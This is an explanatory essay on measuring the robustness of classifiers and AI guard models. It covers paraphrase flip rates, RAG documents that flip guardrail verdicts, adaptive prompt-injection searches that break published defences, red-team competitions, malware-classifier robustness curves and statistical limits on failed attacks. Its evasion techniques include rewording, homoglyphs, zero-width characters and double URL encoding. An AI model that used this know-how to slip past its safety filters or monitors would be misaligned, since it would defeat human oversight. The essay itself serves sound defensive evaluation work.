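In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) found three definitions of failure in use. Here h(x) is the classifier's label for input x, and c(x) is the correct label.

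| Definition | The altered input x′ is a failure if | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | The verdict differs from the verdict on the original |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | The verdict is wrong for the altered input |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | The verdict differs from the correct verdict on the original |

All three definitions agree if the classifier is right about the original and the change doesn't affect the correct verdict. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, consider the definitions nearly equivalent in practice, because accurate classifiers are usually right about the original and small changes rarely alter the correct verdict. But they study images, and small changes to text can easily alter the correct verdict.

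The definitions of risk can give different results for a perfect classifier. Suppose it correctly flags "You must pay a fee to get your parcel" and correctly passes "You must not pay a fee to get your parcel". If the distance limit allows one added word, the second verdict is a failure under both the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. The error-region risk is zero, as it always is for a perfect classifier.

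The definitions can also differ in the opposite direction, as Diochnos and colleagues showed for a simple family of rules. Suppose every input is a list of yes/no features, each equally likely to be present or absent. An input is malicious if it has five particular features, but the classifier flags it only if it has those five and 95 irrelevant ones. This classifier flags almost nothing, but it is still about 97% accurate because only one input in 32 is malicious.

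A random input lacks about 50 of the 100 features that the classifier looks for, so it takes 50 changes on average to alter the verdict. The classifier is therefore very robust under the prediction-change definition, and almost as robust under the corrupted-instance definition. But it takes only about 2.5 changes on average to reach a malicious input that the classifier still passes. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default because it counts that as a failure, while the other two usually don't.

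They also proved that an attack can turn a small error rate into a large one. For inputs with n such random features, changing about 1.17√n features per input can raise any classifier's error rate from 1% to 50%. With 10,000 features, that is about 117 changes. This figure doesn't carry over to emails and programs, because they don't consist of independent random features. The definitions also require only that a bad x′ exists, and an attacker may not be able to find it.

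Every member of E(x) has the same correct verdict as x, so the error-region and corrupted-instance definitions of risk coincide. For harmful items, that risk is 1 minus worst-case recall. The prediction-change definition gives the flip rate, which still differs from this risk because it doesn't count items that the classifier gets wrong in every presentation.

### Paraphrases and six guard models

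Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, measured flip rates for six guard models: two sizes each of Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. The models score a chatbot's replies. A high score here means the reply is probably safe, the reverse of the scores discussed so far, and the threshold is 0.5.

Qwen 1.5 4B, a small language model, generated the replies from prompts in ToxiGen, a hate speech dataset. Pinneri and Louizos had the same model paraphrase each reply, with an instruction to keep the meaning and tone. They then used it to check whether each paraphrase meant the same as the original, and discarded those that failed. They counted a flip if at least one remaining paraphrase got a different label from the original, and reported the flip rate separately for three bands of the original's score.

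| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Ambiguous (0.25 to 0.75) | Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |

Flips in the ambiguous band are unsurprising, since a small change in score can cross the threshold. The first column is more worrying because it suggests that rewording a reply often changes its label to safe, even when the guard model had classified the original as unsafe with high confidence.

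A smaller test used refusals and expressions of agreement that people wrote and checked by hand. Llama Guard 3 8B gave the original refusal an average score of 0.999 across the prompts, and every alternative refusal averaged at least 0.959. Yet 14 of the 19 alternatives differed from the original's score by more than 0.5 on at least one prompt. "I apologize, but I'm not in a position to respond to that inquiry" averaged 0.997 but differed by as much as 0.93. These results are better evidence of fragility than those from the automatic paraphrases, because a polite refusal is harmless however the chatbot phrases it.

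### Training a guard model to agree with itself

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the models to score paraphrases alike, without any human labels. For each set of n paraphrases with scores p_1 to p_n, they computed a target p̂ and adjusted a small number of added parameters to reduce

L = (1/n) Σ_i |p_i − p̂|.

L does not depend on the correct verdict, so a model that scored every reply 0.9 would have a loss of zero. Pinneri and Louizos call such a model "robust in a trivial sense". Training with the average score as the target moved models in that direction. Flip rates fell sharply, but scores drifted upwards, accuracy dropped, and some models no longer placed any replies in the confidently unsafe band.

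Their preferred target depends on the skew of the scores, which they measure by converting the scores to log odds and comparing the quartiles. If a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, the target is around the 25th percentile, so scores of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.90 give about 0.14. If a few score much lower, the target is around the 75th percentile, so scores of 0.10, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 give about 0.86. For a symmetrical set, it is around the 40th. The rule pulls outliers towards the main group, so if the model was right only about the outlier, training reinforces the wrong answer.

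Pinneri and Louizos measured accuracy and expected calibration error on BeaverTails, a set of human-labelled chatbot replies. The flip rates below are for the original replies split at the threshold instead of into three bands. Each cell gives the figure before and after training.

| Guard model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Flip rate, original judged unsafe | Flip rate, original judged safe |
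|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 68.7% → 72.0% | 0.283 → 0.185 | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.3% → 2.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 72.5% → 74.5% | 0.256 → 0.183 | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.5% → 1.6% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 0.047 → 0.089 | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.3% → 3.6% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 80.8% → 82.9% | 0.087 → 0.127 | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.5% → 2.3% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 48.0% → 49.1% | 0.483 → 0.423 | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.8% → 3.6% |
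| ShieldGemma 9B | 47.7% → 49.1% | 0.483 → 0.444 | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, variability fell by about 58%, accuracy improved by about 2.5%, and calibration improved by up to 40%. The accuracy gain is relative and averages about 1.6 percentage points. The largest reduction in calibration error is about 35%, not 40%. Calibration got worse for both Granite models, which were the best calibrated to begin with, and the smaller model's calibration error nearly doubled.

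### Checking the flip rates

The 58% figure comes from an average that gives the three bands equal weight, although they differ greatly in size. Pinneri and Louizos don't state how many replies each band holds, but their percentages allow a rough estimate for the unsafe band. Its figures match fractions with small denominators, such as 5/14, 17/32 and 3/5. Only about 3% of two-decimal percentages match a fraction with a denominator of 32 or less, but five of the band's six figures match one exactly, and the sixth is off by 0.01 points. So the band probably holds at most a few dozen replies for each model. If Granite Guardian 2B's 35.7% is 5 out of 14, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 61%.

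The safe band is far larger. Its flip rate of 0.06% requires at least 1,500 replies, even if only one flipped. For Granite Guardian 8B, the average flip rate over the three bands is 28%, but probably about 4% of all replies flipped. Weighting the bands equally is defensible because a security team cares more about the few unsafe replies than the many safe ones, but the average then depends mostly on a handful of cases.

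The bands create a second problem, because a model's average flip rate can fall just because replies move between them. Pinneri and Louizos also applied temperature scaling, which pulled ShieldGemma 2B's scores towards 0.5 without changing any verdict. The scaling removed no flips, but the model's average flip rate fell from 35% to 1%. Only replies with an original score above 0.996 stayed in the confidently safe band, so the ambiguous band filled with safe replies that rarely flip.

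Splitting the replies at the threshold avoids most of this. Measured this way, training cut the average flip rate for replies judged unsafe from 68% to 45%. The rate for replies judged safe rose in five of the six models. Those rates are low, but nearly all the replies are judged safe. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the increase is about 10 extra flips per 1,000 safe replies, while the 59.1% flip rate for unsafe replies may represent as few as 13 flips.

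Some of the flips may occur because the paraphraser changed the input's meaning. Pinneri and Louizos tested Qwen's equivalence labels on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Of the pairs Qwen labelled equivalent, 64% were equivalent according to the human ratings. Precision exceeded 90% only when they required Qwen's confidence to be at least 98%, and at that threshold Qwen identified under 7% of the equivalent pairs.

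That 64% probably understates its precision on real paraphrases, because only a quarter of the test pairs were equivalent. If 80% of the candidate paraphrases were faithful, the same error rates would give a precision of about 96%. Even then, about a third of sets with ten accepted paraphrases would contain at least one bad paraphrase, which can be enough to cause a flip. One of the paper's example pairs is "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent any unauthorized access", which differ in meaning because the second still lets authorized people in. Llama Guard 3 8B scored them 0.21 and 0.90.

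Pinneri and Louizos also tested four styles absent from training: Shakespearean, legalese, melodrama and pirate talk. Of the 18 flip rates (six models in three bands), 14 fell after training and four rose. Three of the four increases were in the safe band, including Granite Guardian 8B's, from 18.9% to 26.9%. In the ambiguous band, the trained models still flipped on 56% to 82% of replies. The benefit of training on paraphrases seems to carry over to new styles, though less than the headline result suggests, and the study did not test deliberate attempts to evade the models.

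### Guard models that also see retrieved documents

A guard model's verdict can change even when nobody rewords the text it is judging. Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search tool fetches documents and adds them to the user's question before a language model answers. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether harmless documents change the verdicts of guard models that see the combined text. The models tested were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-oss instructed to act as guard models.

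For 6,795 harmful queries, they compared the verdict on the query alone with the verdict on the query plus five Wikipedia passages. Their flip rate is the share of queries for which the two differ. It needs no labels, and She and colleagues stress that it doesn't measure accuracy. They therefore divided the flips into harmful ones, where a correct verdict became wrong, and corrective ones, where a wrong verdict became correct. (They call these negative and positive flips.)

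Verdicts flipped for 3% to 24% of the queries, depending on the model, and for 10.9% on average. An average of 72% of the flips were harmful. The split matters because the two kinds cancel in ordinary recall:

change in recall = flip rate × (corrective share − harmful share).

Llama Guard 4 had a flip rate of 24%, and 90% of its flips were harmful, so its recall fell by about 19 percentage points. If the flips had been split evenly between harmful and helpful, recall would not have changed. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) describes this kind of cancellation in language models that answer questions, where paraphrasing changed many individual answers but barely changed overall accuracy.

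On 1,569 safe queries chosen because they sound dangerous, about 14% of verdicts flipped, but only 33% of those flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. The documents pushed verdicts towards "safe" for both safe and unsafe queries, which removed false alarms but let more attacks through. Raising the threshold for flagging would have a similar effect. She et al. suggest that guard models may associate encyclopedic text with harmless content, or default to "safe" when the input gets complicated. One document was enough to cause most of the flips, and randomly chosen documents also caused flips.

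She and colleagues also tested guard models on 54,179 chatbot replies, showing each model the same reply with and without the documents in the user's question. Verdicts flipped 8.4% of the time on average. The replies had no labels, so they labelled 150 flips by hand and found that 64% were harmful. This share ranged from 33% for Llama Guard 3 to 80% for Llama Guard 4, each based on only 30 flips.

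A prompt telling the guard models to ignore retrieved documents lowered the flip rate on harmful queries for three of the five models, but for four it raised the share of flips that were harmful. These effects can offset each other. If the flip rate falls from 10% to 8% while the harmful share rises from 60% to 80%, harmful flips rise from 6% to 6.4% of queries.

### Consistency and correctness

A classifier that passes everything never flips. Four imaginary classifiers show what the flip rate leaves out.

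| Classifier | Ordinary recall | Flip rate on harmful items | Worst-case recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Flags everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Catches the same 60% of items in every presentation | 60% | 0% | 60% | 1% |
| Catches 95% of originals, and an attack defeats 60% of those | 95% | at least 57% | 38% | 1% |

The first three classifiers all have a perfect flip rate. Worst-case recall distinguishes them, but a classifier that flags every input has perfect worst-case recall, so the false positive rate should be reported with it. The third and fourth classifiers have the same false positive rate, but the third stops more attacks if every attacker adapts, and the fourth stops more if none do.

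Real models can also be consistent and wrong. After Pinneri and Louizos trained ShieldGemma 2B, it became much more consistent on replies it judged unsafe, but it still classified only 49% of the BeaverTails replies correctly.

The flip rate is useful when labels are missing, because if a classifier gives different verdicts on two equivalent inputs, at least one verdict is wrong. The flip rate doesn't show which one, and it misses any error the classifier repeats in every presentation of an item. Identifying the wrong verdicts requires the correct label for each item, but one label covers all of an item's presentations if they are equivalent.

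## Testing by searching for inputs that get through

With a correct label for each item, a tester could in theory find the worst presentation by trying all of them, but there are far too many. If a scam message has 20 words and each word has five acceptable forms, the message has 5^20 versions, or about 95 trillion. A classifier that processes a thousand versions a second would need about 3,000 years to check them all. Picking versions at random doesn't help much when evasions are rare. If one version in a million evades the classifier, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 0.1% chance of containing one.

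Testers therefore search, as an attacker would. They try a version, look at the classifier's response, and use it to choose the next version. If they find a harmful version that passes, the item fails in the worst case, and no further testing can change that. If they find nothing, either no such version exists or the search missed it. A search therefore gives only an upper limit on worst-case recall:

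true worst-case recall ≤ recall under all tested attacks combined ≤ recall under any one attack.

In the middle figure, an item counts as caught only if every attack on it failed, so the figure can be much lower than recall under any one attack when different attacks succeed on different items.

### Five kinds of attack test

| Test | What the tester needs | What follows if no attack gets through |
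|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack set | A list of known attacks | The classifier stops those attacks, but new ones may work |
| Transferred attacks | A substitute model to attack | Inputs that evade the substitute don't work here, but others may |
| Query-based search | The classifier's scores or verdicts, and a number of queries | This search found no evasion within its budget |
| Gradient-based search | The model's parameters, and a score that changes smoothly | Good evidence if the search is known to work on similar models, and very little otherwise |
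| Human testers | Skilled people with time and a reason to try | These people found no evasion in the time they had |

Tests on fixed sets take little effort to run, and anyone can repeat them exactly. They are good for rejecting a weak classifier or noticing that an update has made a classifier worse. Shire and Kim's detector benchmark uses a fixed set.

*BrowseSafe++* adds an adaptive test to its fixed one. The attacker first tries the injection already on a web page. If the agent resists, a language model revises the injection based on the agent's response, and repeats this until the attack succeeds or the attempts run out. Because the first attempt is always the fixed attack, the adaptive attack can't do worse than the fixed one.

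*AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new injections to test defences, doesn't have this safeguard. It requires each new injection to differ from the existing ones, and its adaptive attack sometimes succeeded less often than the fixed attack, especially against weak defences. A tester can avoid this result by counting an item as defeated if either attack defeats it.

### When the search is at fault

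An attack may fail because it doesn't suit the classifier. Rajhans and Khawarev ran three query-based attacks on their XGBoost phishing classifier, which is 98.1% accurate on unaltered data. They averaged its accuracy over the range of permitted feature shifts.

| Attack | How it searches | Average accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Estimates the gradient from tiny changes in the score | 98.0% |
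| HopSkipJump | Uses verdicts to look for the point where the label changes | 65.3% |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes and keeps those that help | 36.2% |

XGBoost's score stays constant until a feature crosses a cut-off point in one of its decision trees, so a tiny change usually has no effect. ZOO therefore estimates a gradient of zero and has no direction to follow. In a separate run, increasing ZOO's queries from 6 to 48 left average accuracy at 97.0%. A tester who used only ZOO would have reported almost perfect robustness. No phisher could make these feature shifts in a real web address, but that doesn't affect the comparison between attacks.

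Settings matter too. Rajhans and Khawarev also attacked a neural network that classifies network traffic, using two gradient-based methods. A single large step cut average accuracy to 71.3%. Ten smaller steps, with the gradient recalculated each time, should do more damage, but with a step size of 0.01 they cut it only to 76.1%. With a step size of 0.05, the figure was 67.9%. The likely reason is simple arithmetic: ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.1, although the test allowed shifts of up to 0.3. (Rajhans and Khawarev instead blame steps that overshoot when the limit is small.)

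Before testers treat a failed search as a sign of robustness, they should run the same search on an undefended system as a control. If it fails there too, the failure is weak evidence that the defence works. In *AutoDojo*, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, so even a useless defence would have had a near-perfect score on that model.

*RAISED* (2026), which trains agents to resist prompt injection, reports testing an attack that learns from a reward for successful injections. In most combinations of model and defence, the reward never rose above zero, so the attack had nothing to learn from. The paper does not count these runs as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

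A failed search is better evidence of robustness when the attack is strong and suited to the defence. Some defences check an agent's actions against a policy. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing them with an attacker who knows that policy. Under this proposal, a near-zero attack success rate would count in a defence's favour only if the attacker had optimised the attack against that defence.

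### Twelve defences tested again

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some use a separate detector, and some rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Most of the original evaluations had used fixed attacks or general-purpose searches not adapted to the defence, and had reported attack success rates near zero.

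All the new attacks repeat the same four steps: propose inputs, score them, select the most promising, and update the method for proposing more. Nasr and colleagues used gradients, reinforcement learning, a search guided by a language model, and human testers, and chose the attack they expected to work best against each defence. Success rates exceeded 90% for most of the 12 defences. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, while the search reached 96%. Nasr and colleagues checked the successes by hand, because an automated search can raise its score without achieving the attacker's goal.

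Four of the defences are stand-alone detectors. The results below are for 80 AgentDojo scenarios with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed in the full benchmark.

| Detector | Fixed attack succeeded | Search succeeded | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
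| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The medians leave out scenarios where the search hadn't succeeded after 800 queries, and the Protect AI attack figures leave out some tasks that its redactions made impossible.

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but the search still succeeded in 71% of scenarios. It was the most resistant of the four detectors, but using it cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed to little more than half. That fits Liu's finding that PIGuard's false alarms would block most harmless AgentDojo tasks. PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced the success of the fixed attack, which was enough to raise doubts about them without an adaptive test.

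These percentages depend on the agent's model as well as the detector, because an attack succeeds only if its text passes the detector and the agent then obeys it. They are therefore not the detectors' miss rates. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no detector, 75% with PromptGuard, 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard. The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a detector, so it gave no information about the detectors on that model.

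Nasr and colleagues tested under conditions that favoured the attacker. Their search received each detector's confidence score as well as its verdict, whereas someone who plants an injection in a web page may learn at most whether the agent obeyed. They also allowed large computing budgets, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it took. In their view, a defence that can be broken with a day of computing on a cluster of graphics processors isn't secure. The budget may matter less than it seems, since the median successful search needed only tens of queries. The confidence scores may have helped more, but the researchers didn't run the search without them.

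In one case, the search succeeded more often when it used information about the defence. That defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and checks whether it still takes the same actions. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios when it used no information about MELON, and in 95% when it used exact details of how MELON worked.

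The success rates can't be used to rank the 12 defences, because the benchmarks and attacks varied. The 12 also weren't a random sample. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted text, because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They note that such systems suit only some tasks.

Later studies found the same pattern, with smaller gaps. In *AutoDojo*, adapting the injections raised their success rate against the DRIFT defence from 3.9% to 9.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 0.3% to 1.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that fixed attacks had low success rates against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, while adaptive attacks had rates of up to 50%. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because the fixed attacks ran on 420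 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases selected as vulnerable. A rate of 50% on those 40 is 20 successes, which would be under 5% of the 420 if no other case were vulnerable.

### Human testers and automated search

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt. The competition and the automated search overlapped on 29 scenarios, each a combination of a task, a defence and an agent's model.

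| Attacker | Scenarios defeated |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search, up to 800 queries | 69% |

Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios, and the automated search did better than two of them. The 100% figure counts a scenario as defeated if anyone succeeded, so it compares up to several hundred people with a single run of the search. Nasr and colleagues think that several independent runs would have done much better than one. The result is good evidence that automated search misses evasions that people can find, but it doesn't show that a typical tester is better than the search.

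The competition's detailed results are also hard to reconcile with the claim of complete success. They list a 0.0% success rate for submissions against GPT-5 behind the Protect AI detector, at both reasoning settings. Either those combinations are not among the 29, or a few submissions succeeded and the rate was rounded down to 0.0%.

The share of submissions that succeed is a poor measure of a defence. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% succeeded with it, but PromptGuard is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The prizes rewarded short attacks, so people who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, and the success rate may largely reflect how many of these they sent. Nasr and colleagues also warn that beginners may account for most submissions, which would make a defence look stronger than it is.

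### Curves of detection rate against attack budget

A single success rate applies to one attack budget. Testers can learn more by repeating the attack at several budgets and plotting how detection falls. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026), in *EXE-Bench*, did this for 30 classifiers of Windows programs. Their budget ε is the size of the change, measured as the number of bytes inserted, deleted or replaced. The detection rate DR(ε) is the share of altered malicious files that the classifier still flags at that budget. The robustness score is the average height of the curve:

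R = (1/ε_max) × ∫ DR(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_max,

where ε_max is the largest change in the benchmark. A score of 1 means that the classifier flagged every altered file.

Ponte and colleagues trained all the classifiers on the same files, which date from 2017 or earlier, and based the attacks on 5,000 programs from the test set. The attacks rewrite or add content without changing what the program does. Each attack could query a classifier up to 500 times, producing ten variants per round and using the responses to choose the next variants. The ordinary score below is F1 on the unaltered test set, at a threshold that gives 1% false positives.

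| Classifier | What it reads | Ordinary score | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER decision trees | Features that experts designed | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn | About 100 KB of raw bytes | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| MalConv | Up to 2 MB of raw bytes | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| NGramConv | About 500 KB of raw bytes | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| ResNet18 | The file converted to a small image | 0.97 | 0.01 |

The ordinary scores differ by 0.02 and the robustness scores by 0.79. A buyer who looked only at the ordinary scores would have no reason to prefer the decision trees to MalConv. ResNet18 failed even against the two weakest attacks, one of which replaces only part of the file's header.

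BBDnn's robustness score may be too high. It processes only about 100 KB of each file, so much of the content that an attack adds falls outside its input. Ponte and colleagues acknowledge that this gives it an advantage. An attack designed for BBDnn might be much more effective, and BBDnn would also miss harmful content outside those 100 KB.

Another 24 of the 30 classifiers are *certifiable*: their design allows a proof that small enough changes can't alter the verdict. Ponte and colleagues tested these only with transferred attacks, which they had optimised against other models, because direct attacks would have taken too much computing power. Direct attacks could only have lowered the scores, so their absence can't explain why all six certifiable versions of MalConv scored below the original's 0.18. The certifiable versions of another network, AvastStyleConv, scored up to 0.19, compared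 with 0.01 for the original, but this apparent gain might disappear under direct attack.

Certifiable models also ran without the 1% limit on false positives, which makes some of their robustness scores misleading. One version of BBDnn ranked third of the 30 models for robustness, with a score of 0.62, but its F1 was only 0.67. About 53% of the files in the dataset are malicious, so a program that flagged every file would have an F1 of about 0.70 and a perfect robustness score.

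Averaging the curve can also hide how well a classifier detects altered files at a particular budget. Suppose one classifier flags every altered file up to half the maximum budget and none beyond it, while another flags half of the files at every budget. Both score 0.5, but an attacker who can add unlimited bytes always evades the first. Small changes also have little effect on the average. If the maximum is 5 MB, changes of up to 4,096 bytes account for less than 0.1% of the score. Readers should therefore look at the curve at the budget they expect an attacker to have.

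Against a perfect attacker, a classifier's accuracy could never rise as the limit on changes to the input is raised, because the attacker can still make a small change. Measured accuracy can rise if the attack used at the higher limit is worse at finding inputs that get through.

The budget can also be a number of queries. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that the most robust model it tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the maximum budget. A tester who stopped at 150 queries would have reported an attack success rate of 13% instead of 34%.

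### What a run of failed attacks proves

Suppose that 300 attacks all fail. If each had an independent chance q of succeeding, the probability of this result would be (1 − q)^300. With q = 1%, that is 4.9%, so a success rate above 1% is hard to reconcile with the result. In general, the upper limit on q at 95% confidence after n failures is

q_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Independent failures | Upper limit on the success rate |
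|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% |
| 15,000 | 0.02% |

The limit applies only to further attacks drawn in the same way, so it can be badly misleading about other attacks. Against PIGuard with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack failed in all 80 scenarios, which would put its success rate below 3.7%, but the search succeeded in 71% of them. The calculation is correct for the fixed attack but doesn't cover the search, which is a different attack.

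The programmer Simon Willison (2026) made the same point about a model that had withstood 6,000 prompt injection attempts. He thought that training models to resist injections seemed to work well, but he still wouldn't use such a model where a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might get through.

The attacks must also be independent, and variants of one message often aren't. If a tester writes 30 versions of each of ten scams and the classifier flags all 300, the tester may have as few as ten independent results, and the upper limit would then be 26% instead of 1%.

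Each query in a search depends on the ones before it, so the queries are not independent trials. An attack on one file that fails after 500 queries counts as one failed search. To estimate how often such a search succeeds, a tester needs to run it on many files, and the sample size n is the number of files.

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an attacker revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds and eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. When ordinary program code checked the model's responses before the user saw them, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. The rule of three would put the leak rate below 0.02%, but it assumes independent trials, and these attacks came from one evolving search. The result is still encouraging because the same kind of attacker broke the other defences, which is reasonable evidence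 that the attacks were strong.

### Developers' results by number of attempts

Some AI developers now publish how often prompt injection succeeds after different numbers of attempts. The last column below shows what the success rate would be if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
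| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan indirect injection test | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan indirect injection test | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from the news site VentureBeat, and the rest from Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The tests differ, so only the last two rows are directly comparable.

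Every success rate for repeated attempts is lower than it would be if the attempts were independent, and the gap is widest when there are many attempts. This is probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, which makes the success rate for one attempt a poor predictor of the rate after 100.

Safeguards lowered the rate for Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. These percentages match 11/14 and 8/14, so the test may have covered as few as 14 scenarios, in which case the difference was only three scenarios.

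VentureBeat also reports a 0% success rate for Opus 4.6 in a coding environment, even after 200 attempts. If those 200 attempts were repeated on each scenario, as in the computer-use test, the n in the formula for the upper limit would be the number of scenarios, not 200. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* does give that number for a test of Opus 5, in which no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. The upper limit is 2.3% if the scenarios are a fair sample of what the agent will meet and the attacker is as good as the one in the test.

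VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents from mid-2026 and found that only Anthropic showed how attackers' success rate rose with the number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score, and Google published no prompt injection results.

OpenAI has since reported that its automated attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). In the Gray Swan test that Schneier cites, attackers succeeded against the same model 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The three figures don't conflict, because they come from different attacks and count different things.

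Readers can misread a success rate even when the report states the number of attempts. Anthropic tested its browser agent with an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment, but calculated the success rate as a percentage of attacks. If such an attacker used all 100 attempts in every environment and succeeded once in each, the reported rate would be 1%, although the attacker had beaten the agent in every environment.

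## Normalising inputs and proving that a verdict cannot change

Even thousands of failed attacks can't show that no evasion exists. For some kinds of change, a defender can rule out evasion by argument instead of by testing. One way is to convert equivalent versions of an input to a single form before classifying them. Another is to build the classifier so that its verdict can be proved to stay the same under the changes an attacker might make.

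### Converting presentations to one form

Normalisation means rewriting every input in a standard form before classifying it. If N is the normaliser and h the classifier, the system's verdict on x is h(N(x)). Whenever N(x) = N(x′), x and x′ must get the same verdict, whichever classifier is used.

Suppose a scam filter looks for the word "parcel". A scammer can write the word in several ways that readers barely notice.

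| What the scammer writes | Step that recovers "parcel" |
|---|---|
| Full-width letters: ｐａｒｃｅｌ | Unicode's NFKC normalisation, which replaces variant forms of a character with the ordinary one |
| An invisible zero-width space between "par" and "cel" | Deleting invisible characters |
| A Cyrillic "а" instead of the Latin "a" | Looking up characters in a table of look-alikes |
| `p&#97;rcel` in an HTML email | Decoding HTML character codes |

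The filter needs all four steps, because NFKC changes neither the invisible space nor the Cyrillic letter. The normaliser must also decode HTML before it deletes invisible characters. Otherwise, a scammer can write the invisible space as the HTML code `&#8203;`, which becomes a space only after the deletion step has run.

A normaliser can also merge too much. If it gives a harmful and a harmless input the same form, the classifier must get one of them wrong. Replacing every Cyrillic look-alike letter would turn the Russian word "сор" (litter) into the English word "cop", so a careful normaliser replaces these letters only in words that mix alphabets.

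Normalisation works best where equivalent forms follow fixed rules, as encodings do. No algorithm can decide in every case whether two programs behave the same, so no normaliser can give two programs the same form exactly when they do. A list of rules also cannot reduce every paraphrase and translation of a prompt to one wording.

### When the classifier and the receiving program read differently

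Normalisation helps only if the filter and the program that uses the input read it the same way. In web addresses, `%2F` stands for a slash and `%25` for a percent sign. Suppose a filter blocks requests for files in the folder "private", and someone requests `private%252Fsalaries`. The filter decodes the address once and gets `private%2Fsalaries`, which looks like a single oddly named file, so it lets the request through. If the server decodes the address twice, it opens `private/salaries`.

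The filter should decode a request as many times as the server does. If the server decodes only once but the filter keeps decoding until nothing changes, the filter would block a harmless request for a file whose name really contains `%2F`.

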